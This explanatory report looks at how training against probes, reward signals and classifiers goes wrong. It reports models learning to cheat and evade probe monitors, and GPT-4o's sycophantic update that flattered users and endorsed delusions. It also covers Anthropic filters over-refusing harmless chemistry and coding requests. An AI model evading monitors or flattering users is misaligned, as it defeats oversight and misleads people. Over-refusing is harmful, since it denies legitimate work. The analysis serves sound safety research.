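Many developers would also like to use the probe as a monitor after training. In one of the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, a probe prevented cheating completely, but the share of cheating answers it caught in a reference set fell from 89% to 48%. This decline was not visible in the model's output. Across the coding runs, dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them avoided this kind of decline, although some models still learned to cheat.

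Results were more encouraging in the toxicity study, where probes kept out of the training still ranked toxic replies above harmless ones 94–99% of the time after training on probe scores, compared with 87% after training on the text classifier's scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing between paired replies by probe score helps preserve the features the probe reads. They didn't test this explanation, and the difference between the methods may not be real, since each had only one noisy run.

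A stricter threshold can also restore some of a detector's usefulness. Many of the lies that passed the detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment still scored well above truthful answers, so lowering the threshold afterwards would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. Developers can also train a new probe on the finished model. This worked well in the toxicity study after training on probe scores, but the new labels came from the same text classifier as the old ones, so the new probes would share that classifier's mistakes.

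## What has been seen in deployed models

Deployed models answer far more questions than any experiment can include, so use sometimes reveals faults that earlier tests missed. Usually only the developer can see both the traffic and the training signals, and it chooses which cases to publish and how much to reveal. Its accounts can establish that over-optimisation happens in widely used products and describe how people noticed it, but not how often it happens, because outsiders don't know how many similar faults developers fixed quietly or never found.

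### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

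OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

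A small change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.63. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.64, although each signal's scores are unchanged. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gives the signals.

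Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures it uses in such tests. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on a test of whether users approve, whatever the quality of its advice. Although the test used new people, their ratings were likely to share the bias of the ratings used in training. Wen and colleagues had already found in the laboratory that training can raise people's approval of answers without making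 the answers more accurate.

The other check was a group of experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

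Within days, there were widespread reports that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In this case the scores were misleading and the testers' unease was justified. We can't tell from this whether testers' impressions are generally a better guide than scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt similar unease about updates that turned out fine. It has nevertheless given such judgements more weight. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

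OpenAI calls its explanation of the failure an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model without the user signal would have shown how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

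The first account attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Only the second mentioned the added reward signal and the testers' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first as "relatively thin", but in Willison (2025) he welcomed the second as much more thorough. Without the second account, outsiders could have concluded that nobody had noticed anything before the launch.

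### A taste for goblins

A harmless fault took months to trace but left much better evidence about its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the search. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

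That didn't seem alarming at the time. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, so they might have produced this concentration of goblins without any special training. To check whether the reward also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

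The comparison is good evidence that training favoured answers with creatures in them, but weaker evidence that the reward responded to the words themselves, since answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The model would learn to mention goblins more often in either case. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test, or how large the difference in scores was.

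This kind of fault is difficult to catch by scoring answers one at a time. A goblin in a single answer may be charming, and a judge of playfulness could reasonably score it highly. The fault is that the same joke appears in thousands of other answers, which the judge doesn't see. An independent check, counting words across many answers, detected the repetition.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the model carried the habit over to responses written without them. That is plausible, but both increases could also have had a common cause, such as goblins in the other training data.

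Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so if reward training has made the model mention goblins more often, the next round of training will reinforce the habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

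OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. A judge's error can therefore persist after the judge is removed if the answers it scored highly have become training data. Mentions of goblins do little harm and are easy to search for, but a tendency to overstate medical evidence could spread in the same way and could not be found with a list of words.

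### What a safety filter costs

Developers publish figures about filters more regularly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes a constitution, which is a set of rules about what is allowed and forbidden, and uses a language model to generate the classifiers' training examples from it.

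Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The refusal figure is quite uncertain because it came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to only 19 extra refusals. Anthropic found that the increase was not statistically significant.

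The successor works in two stages. A probe screens every exchange, and if its score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. False alarms in the first stage therefore use some extra computation but don't necessarily lead to a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

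These figures come from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The filter ran as a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations without affecting what users received. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

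Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper's own comparison is less flattering:

| System | Production traffic refused | Added computation, relative to the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

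Refusals fell by about a third from the 0.073% in the table, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The paper doesn't explain why the previous generation's rate is so much lower here than the 0.38% in the earlier report, though the earlier figure was a rise in refusals in a small sample. The saving in computation is much clearer. The added computation would be about 0.8% (3.5% of the original 23.7%), which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

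The share of harmless queries wrongly flagged can also be high in one field even when the average is low. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first-generation system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at PhD level. If one query in 1,000 were as hard as those in GPQA, wrongly blocking 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. A research chemist might find the product unusable even though most users would never notice the errors. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

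### Retraining a filter in use

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the filters much broader. They covered most requests about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity, and sent flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the new filters covered far more topics.

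Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. False alarms can also become more common after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a classifier retrained that June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to find false alarms and for other safety purposes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company updated its biology filter. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

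A classifier would produce such a fall if it became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or if it simply let more of both through. Measuring the share of harmful requests it missed would distinguish the two cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no rate.

Changes to the rules make the figures even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding product. Part of this fall came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old filter was meant to block. Elsewhere, the announcement describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, but blocking a request that the rules forbid is not a classifier error. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1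 because of its greater cybersecurity skills, so the fall is the net result of changes that pushed in opposite directions.

Outside evidence is thin, but it confirms that false alarms mattered to customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. An AI developer that relies on complaints will hear mostly about false alarms, because users can complain when a filter blocks a harmless request but are much less likely to report a harmful one that it lets through.
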